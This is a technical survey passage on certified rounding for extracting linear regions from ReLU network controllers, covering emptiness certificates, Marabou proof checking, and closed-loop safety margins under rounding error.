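An extraction tool can compute with rounded numbers and still be reliable if it proves that rounding could not have changed any answer it uses. This method, certified rounding, can be much faster than computing with exact fractions. For example, Murray's robustness certifier needs an upper bound on the spectral norm of every weight matrix. An earlier certifier computed these bounds in fractions, which took too long for large networks. Murray runs the same calculation in binary64, tracks the rounding error, and proves that the result is never below the true norm. This is orders of magnitude faster.

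Extraction tools mostly ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a region is empty, so they need a different kind of proof.

### Three answers instead of two

As long as the verifier checks every stored region, keeping a phantom region can at worst lengthen the list and cause a false alarm, but dropping a real region can make a safety proof wrong.

Each test should therefore have three possible answers: the region has volume, the region is empty, or the test is undecided. The tool drops a region only if it can prove the region is empty, so it keeps undecided regions.

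*Rigorous Error Bounds for Finite Dimensional Linear Programming Problems* (Keil, 2009) describes a case in which this rule preserved the correct answer. Neumaier and Shcherbina had constructed an integer program with 20 variables and small whole-number coefficients. The variables in its only solution alternate between 1 and 2, and this solution satisfies all 20 inequalities with equality. Four solvers, including CPLEX and GLPK, reported that no solution existed.

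Such solvers search a tree, narrowing the range of one variable at a time and discarding a branch when its linear program has no solution. Once the first four variables had their correct values, the floating-point solver wrongly reported that the branch was infeasible. A rigorous solver built on Keil's software could not certify this, so it kept the branch. It continued despite several more false reports, and once it had fixed eleven variables, the floating-point solver again found the branch feasible. The whole search took less than two seconds.

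### A certificate of emptiness

Suppose that a region consists of the inputs x with aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for every i. Multiply each inequality by a number yᵢ ≥ 0 and add them all up. Every x in the region satisfies the result,

(Aᵀy)·x ≤ bᵀy,

where A is the matrix whose rows are the aᵢ. If Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy is negative, the inequality says that 0 is at most a negative number, so the region must be empty. The multipliers y are then a certificate of emptiness. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that every empty system of this kind has one.

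Anyone can check a certificate without knowing how the solver found it. For the impossible pattern in the sliver example, both multipliers are 1 and bᵀy is −10⁻⁸. The slack test provides suitable multipliers because a solver that maximises t normally also returns one for each inequality.

Certificates can also be short. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that an empty system in d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. With folded weights, the only variables are the network's inputs, so a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons needs at most six nonzero multipliers per certificate.

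### Repairing the certificate after rounding

The multipliers from a floating-point solver rarely make Aᵀy exactly zero. If the network has one input and Aᵀy is 10⁻¹² instead of 0 while bᵀy is −10⁻⁹, the combined inequality is 10⁻¹²x ≤ −10⁻⁹. This is not a contradiction, because x = −1,000 satisfies it.

If the inputs lie in a box |xⱼ| ≤ R, such distant points do not matter. Within the box, (Aᵀy)·x is at least −R‖Aᵀy‖₁, where ‖Aᵀy‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The region is therefore empty if

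bᵀy + R‖Aᵀy‖₁ < 0.

Steffy and Wolter, in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe the general form of this repair, which they credit to Neumaier and Shcherbina. The repair cancels each leftover coefficient by adding a multiple of one of the box's inequalities, xⱼ ≤ R or −xⱼ ≤ R. The repaired multipliers are then an exact certificate for the region within the box.

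The tool can check the condition without exact arithmetic by computing an upper bound on the left-hand side and rounding outwards, so that rounding can only raise the bound. If the bound is negative, so is the true value. The test is valid for any nonnegative multipliers, but inaccurate ones make it less likely to succeed.

Here are two cases with R = 10 and ‖Aᵀy‖₁ = 10⁻¹²:

| bᵀy | bᵀy + R‖Aᵀy‖₁ | Answer |
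|---|---|---|
| −10⁻⁹ | −9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | empty |
| −10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹² | undecided |

In the second case, the region may or may not be empty. With one input, the combined inequality is 10⁻¹²x ≤ −10⁻¹², and every x from −10 to −1 satisfies it.

The size of the box matters too. With R = 1,000, the sum in the first case would be exactly zero, so the test would be undecided. If an input has no limit, the repair fails unless its coefficients cancel exactly. Steffy and Wolter found that 31 of their 59 test problems lacked a limit on at least one variable. This should be less of a problem for controllers, whose inputs usually have physical limits.

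So far, A and b have been exact, but folded weights contain rounding errors. Keil's method allows each coefficient to be an interval, and a certificate then proves that every system with coefficients in those intervals is empty. Suppose there are five inputs, R = 10, the multipliers add up to 1, and each folded weight has an error of at most 10⁻¹⁴. These errors add at most 5 × 10 × 10⁻¹⁴ = 5 × 10⁻¹³ to the left-hand side, which is two million times smaller than a solver's default tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

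Rounded certificates can't settle cases with no margin. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can't both be on, but the closed inequalities for that pattern still allow x = 0. The best possible bᵀy is therefore 0, and any rounding allowance leaves the test undecided. The tool then keeps a region that contains only one point, which is harmless.

### A certificate of volume

Proving that a region has volume is not necessary for soundness, but it shows that the region is not a phantom. The proof is a ball that fits inside the region. A ball with centre c and radius ρ reaches farthest in the direction of aᵢ at the point c + ρaᵢ/‖aᵢ‖, so it satisfies the i-th inequality if

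aᵢ·c + ρ‖aᵢ‖ ≤ bᵢ.

The tool takes c from the solver, chooses a radius slightly smaller than the one the solver reported, and evaluates each inequality in interval arithmetic. If the upper bound of the left-hand side is at most the lower bound of bᵢ for every i, the region has volume. This proof is valid even if the solver is inaccurate, because the tool checks the actual numbers it received.

For the sliver between 0 and 10⁻⁸, a ball with centre 5 × 10⁻⁹ and radius 4 × 10⁻⁹ passes the test, because it extends from 10⁻⁹ to 9 × 10⁻⁹ and the rounding errors are far smaller than the remaining gaps. But a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ might return the centre 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is outside the sliver. The test is then undecided, and the tool keeps the region.

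Keil makes success more likely by tightening each inequality slightly before calling the solver, so that a slightly inaccurate solution still satisfies the original inequalities. For the sliver, the shift would have to be less than 5 × 10⁻⁹ and the solver's error smaller still, so the tool would first have to scale up the problem, as iterative refinement does.

Keil also proves that this method succeeds at the first attempt if the linear program stays feasible under all sufficiently small changes and the computation is accurate enough. Many practical problems do not meet this condition. Keil cites a study of a standard collection of linear programs, 71% of which could become infeasible or unbounded after an arbitrarily small change. A network with degenerate hyperplanes produces the same kind of problem whenever a tool tests a region without volume.

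### Sign filters

Some algorithms make most decisions by checking the sign of a single number. Edge subdivision, for example, checks the sign of a pre-activation at each vertex. A sign filter computes a rounded value ŝ and a proven bound e on its error. If |ŝ| > e, the true value has the same sign as ŝ, so the program uses that sign. Otherwise, it repeats the calculation with exact fractions.

The constant t = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 from the three-line example needs the exact calculation in both common formats. Each term goes through at most two roundings, so the error limit is about 2u × 0.6.

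| Format | Computed value | Error limit | Exact sum of the stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary64 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻⁵⁵, positive |
| binary32 | 0 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ | −2⁻²⁷, negative |

In binary32, the filter therefore recovers the small triangle that the rounded sum loses.

Filters save time because rounded arithmetic is enough to determine most signs. If an exact calculation takes 1,000 times as long as a rounded one, and one sign in 10,000 needs it, the total time rises by only 10%. Degenerate networks need exact calculations more often, because a value that is exactly zero never passes the filter. A Lyapunov network with many hyperplanes through its equilibrium would need one for each hyperplane.

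At a vertex, the program also has to account for the rounding error in the vertex's position. If the filter fails there, the program must recompute the vertex by solving its defining equations in exact fractions, because evaluating the neuron exactly at the rounded position could still give the wrong sign.

### Why a tree is easier to certify than a list

Certificates for individual regions do not prove that the regions cover every input, but in a decision tree, proving coverage takes little extra work. Each split sends an input either left or right, so an input can fail to reach a leaf only if it falls in a branch that the tool has pruned. If every pruned branch has a certificate of emptiness, every input reaches a leaf.

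The tree for the three-interval network has three leaves and one pruned branch, where x ≤ 0 and x > 1. Adding x ≤ 0 to −x ≤ −1 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1, which certifies that the pruned branch is empty and is enough to prove that the three leaves cover every input.

Rounding the coefficients of a split affects the accuracy of the formulas but not coverage, because both branches use the same stored numbers. Suppose a neuron's true pre-activation is s and the tree stores an approximation ŝ, with an error of at most e. The tree uses ŝ as the neuron's output on the side where ŝ is positive and 0 on the other side, so the output is always ReLU(ŝ), which differs from ReLU(s) by at most e. Later layers can amplify this error, but the layer-by-layer recursion that bounds the execution error also bounds this one. The certificates can then use the stored coefficients as exact values, without intervals.

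The number of certificates is manageable for small controllers. If a network has N hidden neurons and the finished tree has L leaves, one per region, then each level has at most L nodes and each node prunes at most one branch, so there are at most NL certificates. For 300 neurons and 40,000 leaves, the limit is 12 million. With five inputs, these certificates contain at most 72 million multipliers, or about 0.6 gigabytes in binary64. A tool can often save space by proving near the root that a neuron never switches in a large part of the input space, because all the branches below can reuse that proof.

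A list from a marching search needs a separate proof of coverage. One way is to show that each inequality of each region is either redundant, part of the boundary of the input domain, or shared with another region in the list. If some input were still uncovered, a straight path to it from a covered input, chosen to cross only the interiors of facets, would leave the last stored region through a facet. But the region on the other side of that facet is also in the list, so the region the path left could not have been the last.

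This proof needs an entailment certificate (Gokavarapu's term) for every inequality that the tool removes as redundant. The certificate consists of multipliers y ≥ 0 for the remaining inequalities Ax ≤ b, such that Aᵀy equals the coefficients of the removed inequality and bᵀy is at most its right-hand side. The proof also depends on flipping the right neurons at each facet, so the tool has to know exactly which rows coincide.

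Turning the list of activation patterns into a tree afterwards may be easier. A program can sort the patterns by their first entry, then by their second, and so on. Wherever only one of the two possible entries occurs, the program needs a certificate that the missing branch is empty.

This check would reveal the lost sliver in f, the network with the steep climb from 0 to 1. After the tool merges the two hyperplanes, its list contains only the patterns off–off and on–on. Of the two missing patterns, off–on has a certificate, but on–off cannot have one because its region exists. For the same reason, the check would reveal the narrow spike in g, which the usual checks missed.

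### Proof-carrying verification

Gokavarapu's paper, also titled *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates*, develops these ideas into a design for a verifier. Any solver can search for the proof, even one that uses rounded arithmetic. It then exports its multipliers as fractions, and a small separate program checks them exactly. To verify emptiness, the checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that Aᵀy is exactly zero, and that bᵀy is negative. Gokavarapu proves that the checker never accepts a false certificate and that every true linear consequence of a nonempty system has a certificate.

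One of the examples has two neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3/4) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3/4), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2. A standard relaxation replaces each ReLU with simpler inequalities, including zᵢ ≤ xᵢ/4. Adding z₁ ≤ x₁/4, z₂ ≤ x₂/4, x₁/4 ≤ 1/4 and x₂/4 ≤ 1/4 proves the bound without listing the activation patterns.

Checking a certificate in exact arithmetic is fast. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. But a solver's rounded multipliers will usually fail an exact test for Aᵀy = 0, even after conversion to fractions. The solver therefore has to recompute them exactly or use the bounds of the box to cancel the nonzero entries of Aᵀy. The paper gives proofs and hand-worked examples but no implementation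 or timings.

### Marabou's proofs and their checkers

Marabou is a widely used verifier that searches for an input that leads to an unsafe output. Anyone can confirm an input it finds by running the network, but if it reports that there is none, the user has to trust the search. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, modified Marabou to write out a proof that no such input exists.

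The proof is a tree. At each internal node, Marabou splits on whether a neuron is on or off, and each leaf contains a proof that its branch has no unsafe input. The paper's example is the network

y = ReLU(−2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)),

with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Three leaves rule it out:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Contradiction |
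|---|---|---|
| off | not needed | x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0, but it is at least 1 |
| on | off | y is 0, which is below 0.25 |
| on | on | −2(x₁ − x₂) must be at least 0, but it is at most −2 |

Marabou describes the network with linear equations and gives every variable a lower and an upper limit. To prove that a leaf is infeasible, it normally provides a multiplier for each equation. The checker adds the multiplied equations into a single equation with 0 on the right-hand side. It then sets each variable to whichever limit makes the left-hand side largest. If the result is still negative, the equation has no solution within the limits. Like the repaired certificate, this test tolerates inaccurate multipliers because the coefficients do not have to cancel.

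The checker also confirms that the root describes the original problem and that each split covers both states of a neuron in the network. It doesn't have to solve linear programs or choose where to split, so it is much simpler than Marabou.

Isac and colleagues tested the system on ACAS Xu, a collection of collision-avoidance networks. Marabou reported no unsafe input for 113 of the 180 problems, and the proofs for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. They passed these to cvc5, a more precise solver, which proved each branch empty in less than 20 seconds. Without this fallback, 16 of the 113 proofs would have failed the check.

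Writing the proofs made Marabou only 5.7% slower on average, and checking them usually took less time than the original search. But the proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search starts. The checker also used floating-point arithmetic, so it could accept an invalid proof.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) closed the second gap in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*. They rewrote the checker with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. They used Imandra to verify the step from multipliers to an empty branch and all eight rules that Marabou uses to tighten limits on neurons. They also verified that splitting a neuron into its on and off states loses no solutions, which is the main step in the coverage argument for trees. They left the combined theorem, that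 the checker never accepts a false proof, for future work.

Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on 90 problems from robot navigation, and both accepted every proof. The original checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the new one about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. They attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the theorems easier to prove. That seems plausible, because checking a certificate requires only additions, multiplications and comparisons. A checker with outward rounding could avoid most of the exact arithmetic.

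Proof size may be a more lasting problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that it depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### From safety questions to whole partitions

Marabou's proof trees are close to what a certified extraction would need, but they do not contain a partition. Every leaf includes the condition that the output is unsafe, so Marabou can stop as soon as that condition becomes impossible, often before it has determined the state of every neuron. To produce a whole partition, Marabou would have to drop this condition and continue until every neuron is either on or off throughout each remaining branch. It would then store the remaining branches as regions and keep certificates only for the empty branches.

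The main extraction tools do not give this guarantee. Vincent and Schwager, Gaines and Bi, Chang and colleagues, and Yarbrough and colleagues rely on answers from floating-point solvers. Lezeau and colleagues extract whole partitions in exact arithmetic, but only for very small networks, and users have to trust the program. Safe bounds come from mixed-integer programming, and sign filters are common in computational geometry. Both would fit into an extraction tool with few changes.

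In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) modelled the algorithm that the verifier VERAPAK uses to divide up a problem. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm is correct and always finishes. *TorchLean* (2026) includes a proof, in the theorem prover Lean, that a basic method for computing bounds on neuron values is sound. Its branch-and-bound search, which would be closer to a partition, was still in progress. There is no common format for certificates yet, although *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard for describing verification problems, lists one among its proposed extensions.

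The remaining proofs may now take much less effort. Murray developed the machine-checked theory behind his certifier with AI assistants, and checked the definitions, assumptions and main theorems himself. A soundness proof for a tree checker would probably be simpler, because it needs little more than Farkas' lemma and the fact that each split keeps both sides.

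## Which guarantee does a closed-loop safety proof need?

In a closed loop, a small error can grow from step to step even when every region has a certificate. The accuracy required of the conversion depends on whether the system runs the network or the extracted tree, whether the action is continuous or discrete, and what the proof claims. A finite-horizon proof covers a fixed number of steps, an invariance proof shows that the state never leaves a given set, and a stability proof shows that the state settles at an equilibrium.

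### A continuous action over a finite horizon

Suppose the system runs the network while the proof uses the extracted map. Let δ be a proven bound on the difference between the network's action and the map's action at any state. This bound includes the extraction error, the execution error and the error from rounding the input to binary32, since a real position or speed is rarely a binary32 number. If all states lie between −1 and 1 and the controller's slope is at most 10, rounding the input adds at most 10 × 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

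The proof can treat δ as a disturbance, like a small gust of wind. An action error of δ moves the next state by at most Bδ, for some constant B. One step under the extracted controller multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, the growth factor. Let eₜ be the distance after t steps between the state in the proof and the state of the real system. Then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + Bδ,

because the old distance grows by a factor of at most L and the new action error adds at most Bδ. Both versions start from the same state, so e₀ = 0, and after T steps the drift is at most

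Bδ(1 + L + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = Bδ(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1).

If L = 1, the sum in brackets is T. With B = 1, L = 1.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 50, the sum is about 1,164 and the drift is at most 0.012. A proof that the extracted map's states stay at least 0.05 away from every unsafe state therefore also covers the running network, but a margin of 0.01 would be too small.

| Growth factor L | Drift limit after 50 steps | Drift limit after 200 steps |
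|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 1.1 | 0.012 | 19,000 |
| 1.5 | 13,000 | 3 × 10³⁰ |

If L is below 1, the drift never exceeds Bδ/(1 − L), so one modest margin covers any horizon. If L is above 1, every margin eventually runs out, and extra precision adds relatively few steps. With L = 1.1, a margin of 0.05 lasts 65 steps. Moving both the program and the extraction from binary32 to binary64 makes δ about 500 million times smaller, but the margin then lasts only 276 steps.

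The formula can be far too pessimistic, because L describes the worst single step. For example, in a loop that replaces (x, y) with (0.5x + y, 0.5y), one step can make the larger coordinate of an error 1.5 times as big, so the table's bound on drift after 50 steps is 13,000. But errors in this loop die out after a few steps, so if each step adds an error of at most 10⁻⁵ to each coordinate, the total drift never exceeds 6 × 10⁻⁵.

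A verifier can avoid much of this pessimism by adding the disturbance at each step, when it computes a set that contains every possible next state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compute such sets in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, using a tool that bounds the result of a whole closed-loop step over a box of states. Widening the range of actions by δ before applying the dynamics would cover rounding. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a set of admissible perturbations in its definition of the verification problem, and δ could be included in that set.

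*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses the disturbance argument to justify replacing a controller with a neural network that imitates it. The original controller is slow because it solves an optimisation problem at every step, but it tolerates any action error up to a known size. A mixed-integer program finds the largest difference between the two controllers' actions. If that difference is within the tolerated size, the network also brings the state close to the equilibrium. If the network runs in rounded arithmetic, the difference plus the execution error must stay within that size.

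### Invariant sets need a margin at every step

To prove that a set S is invariant under the running network, it is enough to show that from every state in S, the extracted controller's next state lies in S and at least Bδ from its edge. The running network's next state is then also in S, and the same argument applies to each later step. The proof therefore does not need to add up the drift or use the growth factor.

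For example, let one step replace x with 1.1x, clipped to [−0.9, 0.9]. From anywhere in [−1, 1], the next state is at least 0.1 from both −1 and 1, so an error of 10⁻⁵ per step can never push it out of [−1, 1]. A claim about whether the state ends up at 0.9 or −0.9 is much more fragile, because errors near 0 grow by a factor of 1.1 per step and even a tiny one can decide the outcome.

Vincent and Schwager make claims of the fragile kind about their taxiing aircraft, which also has two equilibria. They start with a small set around an equilibrium where the state is certain to settle to that equilibrium, then work backwards to find the states that reach this set in one step, two steps and so on. A state that takes k steps to reach the set can accumulate k steps of drift. The proof carries over to the running network only if the state lands far enough inside the set that this drift can't push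 it out.

Barrier certificates need an extra margin too. The condition that Ren and colleagues check allows the certificate's rate of change to be exactly zero at the boundary. A controller that holds the state still at the edge of the safe set therefore passes, although a program that rounds the state's speed from zero up to 10⁻⁵ would carry it out. The solution is to require the certificate's rate of change at the boundary to be greater than any reduction that an action error of δ could cause. This stricter condition may reject some valid certificates, so the "if and only if" in the original theorem does not carry over.

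### Why a flipped choice is not a small disturbance

For a controller that picks from a list of actions, no small δ exists. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin et al., 2020) models the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which tells the aircraft once a second to fly straight or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. In a head-on encounter, a strong left turn and a strong right turn could have almost equal scores, and rounding could then change the turn rate by 6 degrees per second.

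In their model, the aircraft flies at 700 feet per second and an encounter lasts up to 20 seconds. Suppose rounding flips the first choice, which lasts one second, and the aircraft flies straight afterward in both versions. The two paths end about 1,400 feet apart, and coming within 500 feet of the other aircraft counts as a collision. An error of 10⁻⁵ degrees per second in a continuous turn rate would move the aircraft about 0.02 feet over the same 20 seconds.

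A flip also affects later decisions directly, because the previous command helps determine which of the controller's 45 networks runs next. The verifier therefore has to treat the previous command as part of the state, as Clavière and colleagues do. Chang and colleagues warn that discrete-action controllers tend to amplify the approximation errors of reachability analysis.

### Bands in which the verifier explores both actions

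The remedy is for the verifier to explore both actions in a band around each boundary. Let η be a proven upper bound on the total error in the difference between any two scores, from both extraction and execution, including input rounding. The action the program picks then has a score in the extracted map at most η below the highest, so the verifier has to explore every action whose score is within η of the highest.

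In a region where the difference between two scores is a·x + c, the band extends η/‖a‖ to each side of the boundary. If g₁ is the score for steering left and g₂ the score for steering right in the worked controller with two inputs, the difference between the scores is 7x₁ − 3.5x₂ + 1.5 where all four hidden neurons are on. The folded weights are exact, so if the inputs are binary32 numbers, η is the execution error of 90u, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁶. The length of (7, −3.5) is about 7.8, so the band extends 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ to each side. If two scores tie throughout a region, the band fills it.

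In a decision tree, the band changes only the splits between actions. If such a split tests the score difference d, the left branch gets all inputs with d ≤ η and the right branch gets all inputs with d ≥ −η. The splits on hidden neurons can stay unchanged if the network itself is run, because the bound on the score error holds even when the program computes the wrong activation pattern.

Exploring both actions could double the number of cases at every step, giving about a million after 20 steps. The actual number is usually much lower, because reachability analysis follows sets of states and already has to divide any set that crosses a boundary. The band only makes the two parts overlap slightly. The verifier must allow a new choice at every step, because the program can switch back and forth between actions while the state stays in the band.

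If the proof fails inside a band, one of the two actions is probably dangerous close to the boundary. This is a weakness in the controller, not just the proof, because sensor noise could also flip the action. A proof that already allows for sensor noise of 0.001 has a band more than a thousand times as wide as the one above, so covering rounding as well barely widens it.

### The excluded ball around the equilibrium

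Very close to the equilibrium, a Lyapunov function V decreases so slowly that a verifier with tolerances cannot distinguish a slightly negative change in V from zero. Yarbrough and colleagues therefore exclude a ball around the equilibrium with radius 10⁻⁶, which they report is two to four orders of magnitude smaller than the radii competing tools use. One of those tools, FOSSIL, needs a radius of about 10⁻⁴ because of the tolerance of its solver, dReal.

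The remaining proof still applies to states that start outside the ball. Let c be the largest value of V inside the ball. V decreases wherever it exceeds c, so the state eventually reaches the set where V ≤ c and cannot leave it. This set is somewhat larger than the ball. If V lies between |x| and 10|x| near the equilibrium, the set extends to about 10⁻⁵ from the equilibrium.

A state that starts inside the ball also stays in this set, but the proof establishes nothing else about it, so it may settle, circle forever or drift back and forth. Yarbrough and colleagues describe their result as asymptotic stability, but with the exclusion they have shown only that the state ends up very close to the equilibrium, which is enough for most machines.

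Their result also holds only for some starting states. They check V throughout a given domain, such as a box, but the state can leave the box while V is still decreasing. The proof therefore covers starting states in a level set, {V ≤ r}, that fits inside the box. Li and colleagues restrict their conditions to such level sets for this reason.

Other verifiers put the tolerance into the inequality instead of cutting out a ball. In a code example, Li and colleagues check that

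V(next state) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

So the next value of V is less than 0.9·V(x) + 10⁻⁶, and V keeps decreasing until it is about 10⁻⁵. If V is the square of the distance to the equilibrium, the state ends up within about 0.003 of it, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can correspond to a ball of much larger radius. The tutorial also prints a simplified condition without the 0.1·V(x) term, which would allow V to rise by almost 10⁻⁶ at every step.

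### Rounding can prevent the state from settling

For the running controller, δ may matter more than the ball the verifier excludes. Suppose V decreases at a rate of at least |x| with exact actions, and an action error of δ can slow the decrease by up to 10δ. Then V is certain to decrease only where |x| > 10δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵, this radius is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the radius that Yarbrough and colleagues exclude, so shrinking the excluded ball further would add nothing to the proof for this controller.

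Rounding can also destroy asymptotic stability. Suppose a system replaces x with 1.1x + u at each step, and the controller is u = −0.6·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.6. In exact arithmetic, the controller gives u = −0.6x for x > −1, so the state halves at every step. In binary32, however, x + 1 rounds to 1 for every x between about −3 × 10⁻⁸ and 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the controller outputs 0. A nonzero state in this interval grows by 10% per step until it leaves, and then the controller pushes it back, so it stays within 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the equilibrium but never converges to it.

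The cause is the bias of 1, because small values of x are lost to rounding when it is added. Computing −0.6x directly would avoid the problem, because the rounding error would shrink along with x. The controller of Schwan and colleagues has this advantage near the equilibrium, because it switches from the network to a linear law without biases once the state enters a small invariant set there. Stability is easy to prove for the linear law.

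The sensor needs the same property. A sensor with a fixed step size cannot report states smaller than that step, whatever the controller does. *Stabilization of discrete-time piecewise affine systems with quantized signals* (2015) uses a quantiser with an adjustable scale, which gives finer readings as the state approaches the origin.

V never runs on the system, so there is no execution error to account for. It also doesn't have to match the trained network, since any function that meets the conditions proves the claim. But exact coefficients are still useful because they keep V continuous. Rounded formulas for neighbouring regions generally disagree slightly along their shared boundary, and the resulting jump in V can invalidate the proof.

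They also help with conditions that must hold as equalities. After every training iteration, Yarbrough and colleagues subtract the computed value of V(0) from the output bias to make V(0) zero. Both the evaluation and the subtraction can round, so the real-number network may still have a tiny nonzero value there. Computing V(0) exactly and subtracting it inside the proof removes this error without changing where V decreases.

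### Running the network or running the tree

Chang and colleagues propose verifying the tree but running the network, which is sound if the proof includes the disturbance δ or, for discrete actions, the bands.

The alternative is to run the tree as the controller. The system then uses the same stored coefficients that the verifier checks, so the proof doesn't need to account for extraction error. If the extraction tool lost a sliver, the deployed controller lacks it too, which may make the controller worse but cannot make the proof wrong. A tree is better for this than a list of regions, which can have gaps and overlaps.

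Evaluating a tree still involves rounding. At each node the program computes w·x + b and goes left if the result is at most 0. If the rounding error is at most e, an input can go left whenever the exact value is at most e, and right whenever it is greater than −e. The verifier therefore has to relax every test on the path to a leaf by that test's e, and check the leaf over the enlarged set. This includes the tests on hidden neurons, because the path determines which formula or action the program uses.

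The tree's rounding errors are usually smaller than the network's, since each test is a single dot product. In the worked controller, the formula 7x₁ − 3.5x₂ + 1.5 has an error of at most 36u, compared with 90u for the difference between the network's two scores. The tree should test the sign of w·x + b directly, because rounding in a sigmoid can send small positive values down the wrong branch.

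Memory is the main obstacle. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and biases that take up 53 kilobytes in binary32. Its tree, with 40,000 leaves that each store formulas for five scores, would need nearly 6 megabytes. All 45 trees would take about 260 megabytes if equally large, whereas Clavière and colleagues put the 45 networks at about 3 megabytes. The networks were developed because the original lookup tables, at over 2 gigabytes, were too large for older aircraft computers.

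Engineers face the same problem with explicit model predictive control, which stores a controller as a list of regions with one affine formula each. In *Explicit model predictive control accuracy analysis*, Knyazev, Zhu and Di Cairano (2015) derive an upper limit on the error in the action when a cheap microcontroller stores this list with few bits per number. The limit depends on the number of bits, so a designer can choose enough bits to keep the error below what the safety proof tolerates. A similar calculation would show how far one can compress a deployed tree.

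### Matching the guarantee to the case

The table gives the weakest guarantee that suffices for the conversion. In every case, the linear programs in the safety proof still need certificates or exact arithmetic, because a solver's tolerance could otherwise hide a danger again.

| What runs | Action | Claim | Guarantee for the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted tree | continuous or discrete | finite horizon or invariant set | floating-point extraction, with a margin for evaluating each test and formula |
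| Network | continuous | finite horizon, with drift below the safety margin | certified rounding, with δ as a disturbance |
| Network | continuous | invariant set | certified rounding, with a margin of Bδ at each step |
| Network | discrete | finite horizon or invariant set | certified rounding, with a band around each boundary |
| Network | continuous | the state ends up near the equilibrium | certified rounding, outside a ball whose size depends on δ |
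| Network, with a linear law near the equilibrium | continuous | the state settles at the equilibrium | certified rounding, with errors that shrink with the state near the equilibrium |
| Nothing: the network is a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate | none | conditions that hold with equality | exact arithmetic |
| Network that provably never rounds | continuous or discrete | finite horizon or invariant set | exact arithmetic |
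| Network | continuous or discrete | no usable margin, as in a long unstable horizon or a tie across a whole region | a model of the running program |
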